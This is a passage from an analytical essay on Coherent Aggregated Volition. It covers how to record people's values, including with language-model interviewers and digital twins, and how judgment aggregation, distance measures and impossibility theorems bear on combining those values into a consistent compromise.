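Part of the wavering fits the formula for the kidney choices, which predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either patient when their scores are equal. On the controversial cases, Boerstler and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between the gap in a person's scores for the two patients and how consistently that person answered. But someone who scores the patients almost equally may hardly care, or may care a great deal about both, and their choices can't show which.

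Keswani and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that people partly form their preferences as they choose. The steadier half of their participants tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what they really thought, which would make the later answers the better record, or they may have been tired, which would favor the earlier ones. The choices alone can't settle this, so Keswani and colleagues want future studies to collect people's reasons too.

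The setting of a question also affects the answer. Boerstler and colleagues mention earlier work by Chan and others, in which choices between kidney patients varied with the kind of feedback people got and who gave it. Both kidney studies also shuffled the order of the patients and their features, so some reversals may come from changes in the screen layout rather than the passage of time.

Recent experience can shift people's answers in a consistent direction. *Multicultural Interactions Decrease the Tendency to View Any Act as Unambiguously Wrong* concludes that contact with other cultures made students less inclined to see any act as plainly wrong. The students rated twelve acts, such as tax fraud and cheating on a test, the day before a two-week trip abroad and the day after they returned. Values recorded before the trip would therefore be stricter than those recorded after it.

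People rarely reverse their answers on easy cases, so there is still plenty to record. But the unstable answers come mostly from close and contested cases, where people most need a compromise.

### Language models as interviewers and stand-ins

Goertzel and Pitt suggested that an AI could handle routine public decisions using personal profiles, or "shadows of our beliefs", while people took part directly in contentious ones. Language models can now build such profiles. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built an AI voice interviewer that talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked about their life stories and their views on society, and followed up on their answers. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) and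 told it to answer as that person would. The test questions came from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes.

| Where the prediction came from | Matches with the person's own answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
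| Smaller model with the same material, also trained on other participants' answers to the test questions | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The sensible standard for these predictions is how often people agree with their own earlier answers, and the best models come within a few points of it. Predictions from demographic facts alone are barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. The interviews could also be much shorter, because accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers removed four-fifths of each transcript.

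The gains disappeared in five economic games with money at stake, where the model with the interviews and surveys predicted people's choices no better than the sample average did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when something is at stake. This is a difficulty for CAV, which is meant to go by what people *choose*.

Peng, Gui and colleagues got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They used each person's answers to more than 500 questions to build a model of that person, called a "digital twin", and then compared twin and person on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and near misses earn partial credit, the twins scored 0.748. A model with only demographic facts scored 0.746, and one with no information about the person scored 0.734. The average correlation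 between twins and people was 0.20.

The difference from Park and colleagues' results probably comes partly from the newer model and partly from the tasks, since one survey attitude predicts another well. Park and colleagues also ran a version of Peng's test for stereotyping. When their model had the full material, its answers matched the real person's slightly more often than they matched a stereotype based on age, gender, race and politics.

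Recording what people want and believe may not require new interviews. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German survey. Their best accuracy was 78.8%, on the same kind of scale as Peng's, and their best correlation was 0.59. When the models had all the available answers, they did better with the raw answers than with a written summary of the person, which is a good reason to keep the raw answers.

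Several of the remaining errors lean in one direction, and these matter more to CAV because averaging won't remove them. Even with interviews and surveys, Park's simulated people varied less than the real ones, and their attitudes lined up more neatly with their politics. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), which simulates answers about retirement, finds that models given only demographic facts get nearly all the financial knowledge questions right, while real people make mistakes or say they don't know. Adding about 175 real answers per person cut the overall mismatch by 29%, but the simulated people still answered too many of these questions correctly. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) has simulated respondents read a scenario and rate the motives and character of the people in it, and finds that they understate malice and overstate virtue.

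These errors add extrapolation to the record unnoticed. A model that gives the right answer where Fred would have been wrong has corrected his belief, and one that describes him as thinking better of his neighbors than he does has begun to improve his character. The resulting set describes a better-informed and kinder Fred, although it is supposed to record what he thinks today.

People who waver are also harder to predict. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. This supports Goertzel and Pitt's idea of using profiles for settled questions and asking people directly about contentious ones. A recorder can check a profile by holding back some of the person's answers and testing how well the profile predicts them. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives a language model 20 of a person's kidney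 choices and has it predict the next 20.

Goertzel expected an early prototype of CAV to use only toy agents, but a small one with real people now looks feasible, at least for the recording step. Park's interviewer has already questioned more than a thousand people. Tyler's fear has partly come true, because capable AI arrived before the scanners, but the same AI can conduct interviews. It doesn't need the good goals that Goertzel's reply assumed, as long as people can check the transcripts. It is too early to use models to fill in the views of people who haven't been interviewed, given the direction of the models' errors.

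### What to write beside each answer

Suppose the interviewer asks Maria whether the clinic should close, and she says yes. The first detail to add to her answer is how much the closure matters to her. Ed Porter, another reader of the 2010 post, pointed out that a desire very important to a minority should sometimes outweigh a weaker one held by the majority. Applying that rule requires a record of how strong each desire is. Asking Maria what she would give up to get the clinic closed would help distinguish a strong wish from a passing opinion.

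A person's confidence in her answer needs a separate entry from how much she cares about the question, because she may care a lot and still be unsure. The recorder can ask how sure she is, then ask the question again on another day with the options in a different order and note whether her answer changes.

The record should give her reasons in her own words. If she wants the clinic closed because she believes an embryo is a person, her goal depends on that belief and may change with it. If she objects to the traffic instead, a new parking lot might satisfy her. Reasons also help a later reader judge whether a changed answer came from reflection or fatigue.

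Finally, each of Maria's answers should be recorded with its date and any recent events in her life that might bear on it. For the least stable people in the kidney study, models trained on one session usually made more errors on sessions further from it in time, so old answers from someone who wavers should be trusted less. If a model predicted an answer because nobody had asked Maria, the entry should be marked as a prediction and replaced with her own answer as soon as she gives one.

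## Computing a compromise between people's present values

CAV has to combine everyone's recorded goals and beliefs into a single set that is consistent, compact, close on average to what people already want and believe, and well supported by evidence.

*Coherent Aggregated Volition* states these criteria in words. One simple way to combine them is to turn each into a cost and look for the set G with the lowest total:

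cost(G) = D(G) + a·I(G) + b·L(G) + c·E(G)

- **D(G)** is the average distance between G and the sets people hold, so a low D means high similarity.
- **I(G)** is 1 if G is inconsistent and 0 if it is consistent.
- **L(G)** is the number of clauses it takes to write G down.
- **E(G)** measures how far the beliefs in G go against the evidence.

The weights a, b and c set how much extra distance from the average person the programmers would accept to gain each of the other properties, such as consistency. If distance is the number of statements on which two sets differ, a = 0.5 means that the programmers would move the result half a statement further from the average person to make it consistent.

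### A population divided over farming

Suppose a population has views on three statements:

- **p:** Farm animals suffer much as people do.
- **q:** What suffers so should not be farmed.
- **r:** Animals should not be farmed.

This example assumes that r holds exactly when p and q both do, which leaves out other reasons to oppose farming, such as its effect on the climate. Three digits show a person's views on p, q and r in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The 40% of people who hold 111 want farming to end. Another 30% hold 100, so they believe animals suffer but don't think this rules out farming. The remaining 30% hold 010, so they think such suffering would rule out farming but don't believe farm animals experience it.

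Each of these people is consistent. But if they vote on the statements one at a time, p and q each pass with 70% and r fails with 40%. The result, 110, is inconsistent. It means that animals suffer as people do, that nothing that suffers this way should be farmed, and that farming animals is acceptable.

| Candidate set | Consistent? | Differences from 111 (40%) | Differences from 100 (30%) | Differences from 010 (30%) | Average |
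|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | No | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 111 | Yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | Yes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 010 | Yes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 000 | Yes | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

The other three possible sets are inconsistent and have average distances of at least 1.6. If only closeness counts, the contradictory 110 is chosen. If the penalty for inconsistency is more than 0.2, 111 is chosen and the AI would try to end farming, although 60% of people disagree. The three sets that people actually hold are all two statements apart, so choosing among them by average distance means choosing the one with the most supporters. If slightly more than 5% of the population moved from 111 to 100, 100 would be chosen instead.

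Evidence can also change the winner. Suppose good evidence turns up against p, the only factual claim, and ignoring it adds a penalty of c. The total penalty for 111 rises to 1.2 + c, while the total for 010 stays at 1.4. If c is more than 0.2, 010 wins and the farms stay open, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether suffering matters.

Here, CAV gives the same answer as telling everyone the truth would, provided that people then reason by the rule. The 40% who held 111 would give up p, and therefore r, and end up at 010. But if c is lower than 0.2, CAV keeps the false belief. The more people hold that belief, the higher c must be to remove it. If 60% held 111 and the rest were evenly divided between 100 and 010, c would have to be above 0.8.

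Compactness matters when people want many different things. Suppose 5% of the population want to keep old orchards for their wild bees, and nobody else has a view. Leaving this clause out puts the result one statement further from 5% of people, so including it reduces the average distance by 0.05. If b, the penalty per clause, exceeds 0.05, the clause is left out even though nobody objects to it. A clause that everybody wants reduces the average distance by 1.0, so it survives a much higher penalty. Yudkowsky warned that ten commandments would leave out most of what people value, and a high penalty per clause could also exclude values that few people thought to mention.

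### What belief merging and judgment aggregation add

Legal scholars found the farming problem in court decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives an example from Kornhauser and Sager, in which a defendant is liable exactly when a contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. One judge accepts both conditions, and each of the other two accepts a different one. Two of the three judges therefore accept each condition, but two also find that the defendant isn't liable. *Merging Judgments and the Problem of Truth-Tracking* (Pigozzi and Hartmann, 2006) describes the same result in a group of seven people who split three, two and two, which is close to the split over farming.

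Judgment aggregation is the field that studies such cases. Its impossibility theorems showed problems with voting on linked statements separately, so researchers looked for rules that consider whole sets of views. Pigozzi (2006), in *Belief Merging and the Discursive Dilemma*, borrowed such a rule from belief merging, a branch of computer science that combines conflicting databases or expert opinions. She argues that the paradox arises only when the options include inconsistent results.

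In Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, a typical merging rule takes a constraint μ that the result must satisfy, a distance d between two sets of views, and a function f that combines the distances for n people. It then picks the result ω that satisfies μ and minimizes

f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

where K₁ to Kₙ are the people's own sets. (If someone's set leaves questions open, the distance runs to the nearest way of filling them in.) In the farming example, μ is the rule that connects p, q and r, d counts differences, and f adds them up. If inconsistency had an unlimited cost and compactness and evidence had no weight, CAV would be the same procedure. Goertzel's post doesn't mention this literature, but half of his proposal already had a well-developed theory when he wrote it.

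That theory includes nine conditions for a reasonable merging rule. For example, a rule that merges two people's views must not favor either person, and if everyone's views are compatible and satisfy the constraint, the result must contain all of those views. Adding up the distances meets all nine, but CAV's compactness penalty can violate the condition about compatible views. In a village where people agreed about everything else, the wish to keep the orchards would conflict with nothing, but a high penalty per clause would still remove it.

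*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) points out that adding up differences gives the same result as majority voting whenever the majority's views are consistent. A version of CAV that uses a plain average therefore improves on majority voting only when the majority's views are inconsistent or when evidence or compactness changes the result. People who already accept majority voting may find CAV easier to accept because of this similarity.

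Goertzel also allows people to be inconsistent, which judgment aggregation normally doesn't. Someone might believe both premises but still want farms (110). Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe merging rules that compare a candidate with each of a person's statements separately and then combine the results, so that an inconsistent person's views still count.

Looking for the closest consistent set isn't the only option. Miller and Osherson, in *Methods for distance-based judgment aggregation*, compare four methods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how the other three work. All of them apply when the majority result is inconsistent:

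- **Endpoint** starts from the majority result and moves to the nearest consistent set. In the farming example, 111, 100 and 010 are all one change away from 110, so the method can't choose between them.
- **Full** makes the fewest changes to people's own sets that give a consistent majority, and keeps everyone consistent. In a population of 100, it takes 22 changes to reach 111 but only 21 to reach 100 or 010, so farming continues by one change.
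- **Output** does the same but lets the altered individuals contradict themselves. Reaching 111 then takes 11 changes, because 11 people need only switch their answer on r, and farming ends.

All three are ways to find a small change that removes a contradiction, so the programmers can't choose among them just by requiring that the change be small.

### The choices Goertzel leaves open

Goertzel lists six open questions: how to average, how to measure compactness, which logic to use for judging consistency, how to measure evidence, how to weigh the criteria against one another, and which search program to run.

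The choice of average matters in a second population, where 51% hold 111 and 49% hold 000. A plain average gives every difference equal weight. Squaring the differences before averaging makes a big disagreement with one person count for more than small disagreements with several.

| Candidate set | Average difference | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1.47 | 4.41 |
| 000 | 1.53 | 4.59 |
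| 100 or 010 | 1.51 | 2.53 |
| 110 (inconsistent) | 1.49 | 2.47 |

The plain average picks 111. With squares, 100 and 010 tie for first, as long as the penalty for inconsistency is more than 0.06. Goertzel suggests trying averages with various powers, including squaring. The winner changes at a power of about 1.04, so a very small change in the formula reverses the decision about farming.

Two programmers who both used a squared average could get opposite results, depending on whether they squared differences or similarities. Goertzel's criterion is average *similarity*. If similarity is 3 minus the number of differences, squaring it gives 111 a score of 4.59 and 100 a score of only 2.47, because squaring now rewards a perfect match with 51% of people more than a partial match with everybody.

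Konieczny and Pino Pérez treat the choice of power as a way to tune how far a result should satisfy everyone. In their example, four people own apartments in the same building, and adding two or more facilities would raise the rent. Two owners want a swimming pool, a tennis court and a parking lot. The third wants nothing built and the lowest possible rent, and the fourth wants the court and the parking lot without a rent increase. Adding up the differences gives all three facilities and a higher rent. Considering the unhappiest person first gives either the court or the parking lot, at the old rent. Nobody proposed this, but it seems a decent compromise, and I doubt many neighbors would mind.

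The compromise over farming is harder to defend. Nobody in the second population holds 100 or 010. Each combines one premise held by the 51% who want to end farming with the decision favored by the 49% who don't. If the result is 100, it includes the claim that animals suffer as people do only because 100 is halfway between the two camps.

Compromise is a strange way to settle a question of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two financial experts, one of whom expects four shares to rise while the other expects them all to fall. Under a rule that spreads dissatisfaction evenly, the result is that exactly two will rise, with no indication of which two. Konieczny and Pino Pérez note that beliefs can match the true state of the world, whereas the idea of a "true goal" makes little sense. Coherent Aggregated Volition averages beliefs and goals together, so it can depart further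 from people's beliefs to stay closer to their goals, or the reverse. The programmers could settle factual questions on the evidence alone and average only people's goals, but that would be the strict factual correction that Goertzel wanted to avoid.

A set's compactness depends on the language used to write it. Because r is true only when p and q both are, the single clause "r" is enough to state 111. The other consistent sets take two clauses each, so 111 gets an advantage of b. If the language had one word for "suffers but may be farmed", 100 would be just as short as 111. Goertzel recognizes the problem and expects different sets to come with different measures of simplicity.

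A logic that lets statements be held by degree can remove the contradiction. The result could then give p a probability of 0.7, q 0.7 and r 0.4. These numbers are consistent, because two events that each have a probability of 0.7 can happen together as rarely as 40% of the time. But the AI still has to decide whether to close the farms. If it acts on every statement with a probability above 0.5, it accepts p and q but rejects r, which is the contradictory result 110 again.

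Degrees also make it harder to say which of two people is closer to a candidate set. *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (2019) discusses two measures that generalize the count of differences, the sum of the gaps and the straight-line distance. Suppose Ann differs from the candidate by 0.5 on one statement, and Ben differs by 0.3 on each of two. Ann is closer by the sum of the gaps (0.5 against 0.6), but Ben is closer by straight-line distance (0.42 against 0.5).

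Assessing evidence requires a theory of what counts as evidence. If behavior and brain anatomy count, the evidence for p could be strong, but if only a spoken report of pain counts, no farm animal could provide any.

Instead of choosing weights, the programmers could look for a Pareto optimum, which is a set that can't improve on one criterion without doing worse on another. Suppose the evidence goes against p in the first population. Leaving compactness aside, three sets then qualify: 110 is closest to people, 111 is the closest consistent set, and 010 is the closest consistent set that fits the evidence. This rules out 100 and 000, but somebody still has to choose among an inconsistent set and two consistent ones with opposite verdicts on farming.

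The search program matters once there are more than a few statements. Three statements give 8 possible sets, and 30 give more than a billion. With 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so no computer could check them all. A program has to use shortcuts and may miss the best set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a method by Grandi that needs less computation, the average-voter rule, which considers only the sets that people submitted and picks the one closest to everybody else's. The rule would choose 111 in both farming populations, even with squared differences, and would never produce a view that nobody holds. But it rules out the apartment owners' compromise, and with hundreds of statements, even the most typical person will have some odd opinions that the AI would adopt.

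### Agreeing on what counts as similar

All of these calculations also need a way to measure the distance between sets. Counting the differences is one option, but *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) calls it "highly arguable" whether this count is the best measure of dissimilarity.

Duddy and Piggins criticized it for counting some disagreements twice. People who hold 111 and people who hold 100 disagree about farming only because they disagree about q, yet the count between their sets is 2. Duddy and Piggins would instead count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one set into the other, which here is 1. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) includes a measure of this kind, which counts the steps from one consistent set to another.

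On this measure, the average for 111 in the first population falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and the average for 010 falls from 1.4 to 1.0, so the lead of 111 doubles to 0.4. If ignoring the evidence against p adds a penalty of 0.3 to 111, the farms stay open under the simple count but close under the count of coherent changes. I find Duddy and Piggins's argument persuasive for views that follow from one another, but many people would say they formed their view on farming first and found reasons for it later.

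Some people may care much more about what happens to the farms than about anyone's reasons. Suppose a disagreement about r counts w times as much as a disagreement about p or q. Then the average distances are:

111: 0.6 × (1 + w)  
100 or 010: 1 + 0.4w

These are equal when w = 2. If w is lower, 111 wins. If w is higher, 100 and 010 win, because 60% of people reject r and their objection then counts for more than their agreement with one of its premises.

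Goertzel's answer is to apply the same method to the measures of similarity themselves. He supposes that each person has their own sense of which views are similar, and suggests looking for a shared measure that is compact and close, on average, to the ones people use. Few people could write down their own measure, but an interviewer could describe pairs of views to Maria, ask which view in each pair is closer to hers, and roughly estimate her w from her answers. Goertzel expects people to differ less about similarity than about their goals and beliefs, which is plausible, though he gives no evidence for it.

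Goertzel says that the second level has to assume some default way to compare measures with one another. Suppose 60% of people use w = 1 and 40% use w = 4. If the program minimizes the average gap, it chooses w = 1 and farming ends. If it minimizes the average squared gap, it chooses the mean, 2.2, and farming continues. So the second level also depends on the choice of average, which can reverse the result again. Goertzel thinks that adding a third level would be overkill, and he is surely right, since it would need its own default.

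He adds that one could choose a measure of evidence in a similar way, by looking for one that is compact and close to those people use. This seems riskier, because if most people trusted rumors more than experiments, the shared measure might also give rumors more weight, and the evidence criterion would stop correcting the errors that rumors had spread.

### Repairing beliefs one at a time

A simpler way to try to reach a consistent set is to fix one contradiction after another. Goertzel had tried this in experiments with PLN, his probabilistic reasoning system. He started with inconsistent beliefs and repeatedly replaced one with another that fit the rest better. He reports that the result was sometimes very different from the starting set, even when there was a consistent set close by, but he gives no figures for how often this happened or how large the sets were.

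For example, suppose a father believes that it rained last night, that the lawn is dry, that the children will play outside, that the house will be quiet and that the baby will nap. Dropping only the belief about rain would make the rest consistent. But a program that kept that belief would change the other four in turn, so that the lawn is wet, the children play inside, the house is noisy and the baby stays awake. Each change leaves a milder conflict than the one before, since rain almost always wets a lawn but babies sometimes sleep through noise.

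Goertzel uses the experiments to argue against CEV. If people's wishes develop through a series of small improvements, they may end up far from where they started, even though a coherent version of their present values was close by. He acknowledges that repairing beliefs in PLN isn't quite the same as CEV. The argument also works only for someone who wants to stay close to present values. Yudkowsky would accept a distant result if people had good reasons for each step, though the accidental order in which they fixed their beliefs is not a good reason.

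CAV has the same problem, because a program that searches by small changes can get stuck on a poor answer. But unlike the father's program, a CAV program can compare its result with its starting point, because CAV's score includes similarity to people's present sets. It can then try again from a different starting point.

### Whether the open choices are a strength

Goertzel calls the number of open choices in CAV "a feature not a bug". He presents CAV as an approach that thoughtful people could use to produce a family of goal-and-belief sets rather than a single correct one, and he expects different groups to argue for different settings. He strongly suspects that CEV would have just as many open choices if somebody specified it as precisely.

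He is probably right about CEV, which also has to combine many people's wishes and can't do it without some kind of average or vote. Listing the choices so that people can argue about them is also better than having a programmer make them without telling anybody. The choices don't make every result possible, since in the first farming population 000 doesn't win under any of the settings tried above.

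The defense is weaker for the decision that people care about. In the same population, with identical data about what people want and believe, farming ends if w is 1 and continues if w is 3. A farmers' union and an animal charity could each run the program in advance and then campaign for the setting that suited them. They would still be arguing about farming, but in terms of weights and exponents that most of the population couldn't follow. Requiring everyone to agree on the settings before seeing any results would help, but they would still need a way to decide which settings to use.

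The AI could instead try every reasonable setting and act only where the results agree, much as CEV acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. But the consistent sets that win under one setting or another are 111, 100 and 010, and all they have in common is that at least one of p and q is true, which isn't enough to decide what the AI should do about any one farm.

Goertzel also argues, in the comments on his post, that common human goal-and-belief sets are very similar compared with all the others that could exist. Where this is true, the settings matter much less. If 95% of people held 111 and 5% held 000, the power in the average would have to exceed 7 before a compromise beat 111, compared with 1.04 when the split was 51 to 49. So under almost any settings, CAV could give the same answer about whether to turn the solar system into paperclips. But people are closely divided on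 farming, so whoever chooses the settings may in effect decide that question.

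## Testing the compromise for conflict, lost minorities and manipulation

People therefore need ways to check a compromise that don't depend on whether they like its verdict.

| What to check | How a failure shows |
|---|---|
| Conflict | Acting on one part of the set regularly undoes another part |
| Side issues | The verdict between two options changes because of people's views on a third |
| Minorities | Something that matters enormously to a few people disappears, though the rest hardly care |
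| Manipulation | Somebody gets a result they prefer by misreporting their views |
| Membership | The verdict changes when the designers count a different group |

### Conflict inside an averaged set of values

In 2010 Phil Goetz, a writer on LessWrong, argued against averaging people's values, which several people had suggested as a way to carry out CEV. He models a person's values as a network. Each value i has a strength vᵢ from 0 to 1, which is how strongly the person holds it. A link wᵢⱼ gives the correlation between what two values recommend, from −1 (always opposite actions) to 1 (always the same action). Strengths differ from person to person, but the environment fixes the links, so they are the same for everyone. Adding up over all pairs of values gives a person's internal conflict:

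conflict = −Σ wᵢⱼ vᵢ vⱼ

Two strong values that recommend the same actions lower the total, and two that recommend opposite actions raise it.

An artificial person could have the population's average strength for every value. Another could be a patchwork, taking its strength for each value from a real person picked at random. Because the picks are independent, the patchwork's expected vᵢvⱼ is the average of vᵢ times the average of vⱼ. This equals the averaged person's vᵢvⱼ, so the two have the same expected conflict. Goetz assumes that real people have less conflict than a random patchwork because evolution and reflection have removed some of their contradictions. If so, the averaged person has more conflict than real people typically do.

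That assumption can be tested. The extra conflict is the sum, over all pairs of values, of the link between the two values times the covariance of their strengths across the population. It is positive if people who hold one value strongly also tend to hold the values that go with it. Goetz thinks they do, and says he seldom finds vegetarians who are against welfare.

His worked example has three values, A, B and C, with links AB = 1, BC = 1 and AC = −1. For instance, A could be a new factory, B keeping young people in the village, and C peace and quiet. The factory's jobs and the quiet would both persuade young people to stay, but the factory is noisy.

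| Whose values | A, B, C | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| A villager who wants the factory | 1, 1, 0 | −(1 + 0 − 0) = −1 |
| A villager who wants quiet | 0, 1, 1 | −(0 + 1 − 0) = −1 |
| Their average | ½, 1, ½ | −(½ + ½ − ¼) = −0.75 |
| The average with A raised to 1 | 1, 1, ½ | −(1 + ½ − ½) = −1 |

Neither villager can lower their conflict by changing any of their values. The average isn't stable in this way, because raising A alone lowers its conflict to −1. The example also confirms the general result, because the four equally likely patchworks score −1, −1, −1 and 0, which averages −0.75.

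These links can't be correlations, because if A and B always recommend the same action, and so do B and C, then A and C must agree too. Correlations of ½, ½ and −½ are possible, though, and using them only halves every score, so the argument still holds.

Goetz's readers objected that low conflict isn't the same as goodness. One said that a machine that wants only paperclips has hardly any conflict. Another gave the example of a shopper who prefers large loaves of bread to small ones and cheap loaves to expensive ones. These preferences conflict because large loaves cost more, but the shopper has no reason to start liking small or expensive bread. Goetz replied that he meant conflicts between moral rules, as when someone tries to be both a soldier and a Christian who loves his enemies. He added that he was claiming only that more conflict is worse.

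A third reader questioned even that, using the example of abortion. One side thinks that abortion is terrible for the fetus and that a ban would be no great hardship for women, and the other side thinks the reverse. Averaging the two gives the view that abortion harms the fetus and a ban harms women. This view contains more conflict, but it may be more accurate, because people's tidy views come partly from biases. A high conflict score is therefore a poor reason to reject a compromise, though it is a good reason to inspect it.

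The argument doesn't defeat CAV, because CAV searches for a consistent set near people's own and needn't accept the average. In the village, a set that avoids the conflict can be just as close to people's own as the average is. If distance is the sum of the gaps in strength, every set with B = 1 is on average 1 away from the two villagers, whatever A and C are. But CAV requires only *logical* consistency, and wanting both a factory and quiet isn't a logical contradiction. An AI could meet CAV's criteria and still spend half its effort building factories and half muffling them. To prevent this, the programmers would have to add a criterion against practical conflict.

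Goetz also considered an argument for averaging from machine learning, where combining several programs' predictions usually gives better results than any one program alone. He replied that those programs all have the same goal. This suggests that averaging people's beliefs is safer than averaging their goals, and CAV averages both at once.

### Two impossibility theorems

The court case about the contract, in which the judges' majorities contradict one another, has no perfect solution. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* traces the study of such cases to a theorem that Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002. Suppose two or more people judge the statements p, q and "p and q". No rule for combining their judgments can do all of the following:

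- accept any combination of individual views, as long as each person is consistent and answers every question
- always give a result that is consistent and answers every question
- count everyone equally
- decide each statement only from people's views on that statement, by the same standard for all statements

The three judges show why. Two of them support "there was a contract", two support "the defendant broke it" and two support "not liable". If two supporters are enough for a statement to pass, all three pass, and they contradict one another. If two aren't enough, the opposite statements must pass with one supporter each, and the court finds the defendant liable while also finding that there was no contract and no breach.

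CAV gives up the last condition. It compares whole sets, so its verdict on liability also depends on what the judges think about the contract. Applying different standards to different statements wouldn't have been enough. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) recounts Dietrich and List's result that, in a broad class of logics, any rule that decides statements separately is a dictatorship, which always copies one person.

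Kenneth Arrow had proved a similar theorem about rankings around 1950. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible combination of people's rankings into a group ranking and also meet these three conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how people order X and Y.
- The rule is not a dictatorship.

Suppose a town can afford an arena, a bridge or a clinic, but only one of them. 15% of residents rank them arena, bridge, clinic. Another 45% rank them bridge, clinic, arena, and the remaining 40% rank them clinic, arena, bridge. Then 55% prefer the arena to the bridge, 60% prefer the bridge to the clinic, and 85% prefer the clinic to the arena, so each option loses to another by majority vote.

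If CAV had to include a ranking, it would again give up the condition that each pair be decided separately. The consistent ranking closest to people's own is bridge, clinic, arena, which differs from residents' rankings on an average of 1.10 pairs, compared with 1.20 for the runner-up (clinic, arena, bridge). The bridge ranks above the arena although most people prefer the arena, and without the clinic the arena would win. This is tolerable if the clinic is a real option, but a mayor who wanted the bridge could put it first by proposing a clinic that nobody intended to build.

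Other methods treat the same town differently.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Closest consistent ranking | Bridge, then clinic, then arena |
| Borda rule (2 points for a first place, 1 for a second) | Clinic 1.25, bridge 1.05, arena 0.70 |
| Maximal lottery | A random draw: bridge 70%, arena 20%, clinic 10% |
| Undecided comparisons | The clinic is better than the arena, and the bridge's place stays open |

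AI companies already use something close to the Borda rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a program turns the comparisons into scores that guide the model's training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that under ideal conditions these scores rank answers exactly as the Borda rule would. The rule favors options that few people strongly dislike, such as the clinic, over polarizing ones.

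A maximal lottery is a random draw with odds set so that, on average, no majority would prefer any other option or draw. Halpern and colleagues report a reason to use it for more than breaking ties. In their model, no other method that uses only anonymous comparisons can guarantee a substantially smaller loss of welfare in the worst case. A town might accept a random draw to settle a decision about a bridge, but it is hard to imagine people accepting one for an irreversible decision.

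Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, proposes leaving some comparisons undecided. He proves that a circle like the town's needs at least two undecided comparisons, because any two decided ones would settle the third. The table keeps the comparison with the largest majority. He also suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI, partly because it assumes that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences. This is sound if the AI can measure that strength.

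### Small groups with strong wishes

Goertzel doesn't mention strength of preference in his criteria. When Ed Porter raised this on behalf of minorities, another reader, David Hart, guessed that a later version of CAV would include importance. Goertzel agreed that the issue mattered and left it for a longer write-up.

Suppose 90 of 100 villagers mildly want a road across a field where the other 10 have buried their parents. If CAV weights everyone equally, building the road is an average of 0.1 away from the villagers' views and sparing the field is 0.9 away, so it favors the road. If it multiplies each disagreement by how much the person cares, it spares the field once each of the 10 cares more than nine times as much as each of the 90.

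Somebody then has to compare how strongly different people care. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that people refuse to trade some of their values for anything. One person might say that nobody may ever pollute heavily, and another that nobody may ever restrict driving. An AI that took both at their word would have to treat two opposing values as infinitely strong. It could cap the strength of each value, but that would misrepresent both people.

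Recent work makes measuring how strongly people feel look easier. With one comparison per person, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split evenly between passionate camps. But Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people hold each kind of preference. How long someone takes to answer can also indicate the strength of their preference.

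Even with good measurements, compactness can remove what minorities value, as with the old orchards, and these losses can add up. Suppose a country has 100 groups, each with 1% of the population and a festival that nobody else minds. Keeping a festival adds 0.01 to closeness, so if each clause carries a penalty of 0.02, the AI drops all 100. Everyone loses a festival, and the total loss of closeness is as large as if the AI had dropped something the whole country wanted. A single clause, "keep every group's festival", would have saved them all for one penalty of 0.02. Compactness is therefore most likely to remove values that nobody has found general words for.

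A very high penalty could reverse a unanimous wish. Suppose everybody wants a park without vehicles, except for ambulances. If the penalty for a clause is more than 1, the result may shrink to "no vehicles in the park", and the AI would turn the ambulances away. Halpern and colleagues describe a proven failure of this kind in learning from human feedback. When a program has to score all answers with one simple formula, it can rank one answer below another even though everyone prefers the first. The proof doesn't cover CAV, but the cause is similar, since one simple description has to fit many views.

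### What people gain by lying

When the strength of people's preferences counts, they have a reason to exaggerate it. Suppose five neighbors want to spend $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000 on a park. The amount with the lowest average squared distance from their preferences is the mean, $40,000. If the last neighbor claims to want $100,000, the mean rises to $48,000. The amount with the lowest average plain distance is the median, which is also $40,000 and doesn't change with the lie. Squaring the distances produces results that are less extreme for the people who lose, but it also rewards people who pretend to be extreme.

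Plain distance becomes unreliable when the statements depend on one another. Suppose a valley has an old dam, and its 100 residents consider whether the dam is unsafe and whether unsafe dams should come down. The 40 who say yes to both want to remove it. Another 35 think it is unsafe but would keep unsafe dams, and the other 25 think unsafe dams should come down but that this one is safe. As in the farming example, distance counts differences on the two premises and the conclusion.

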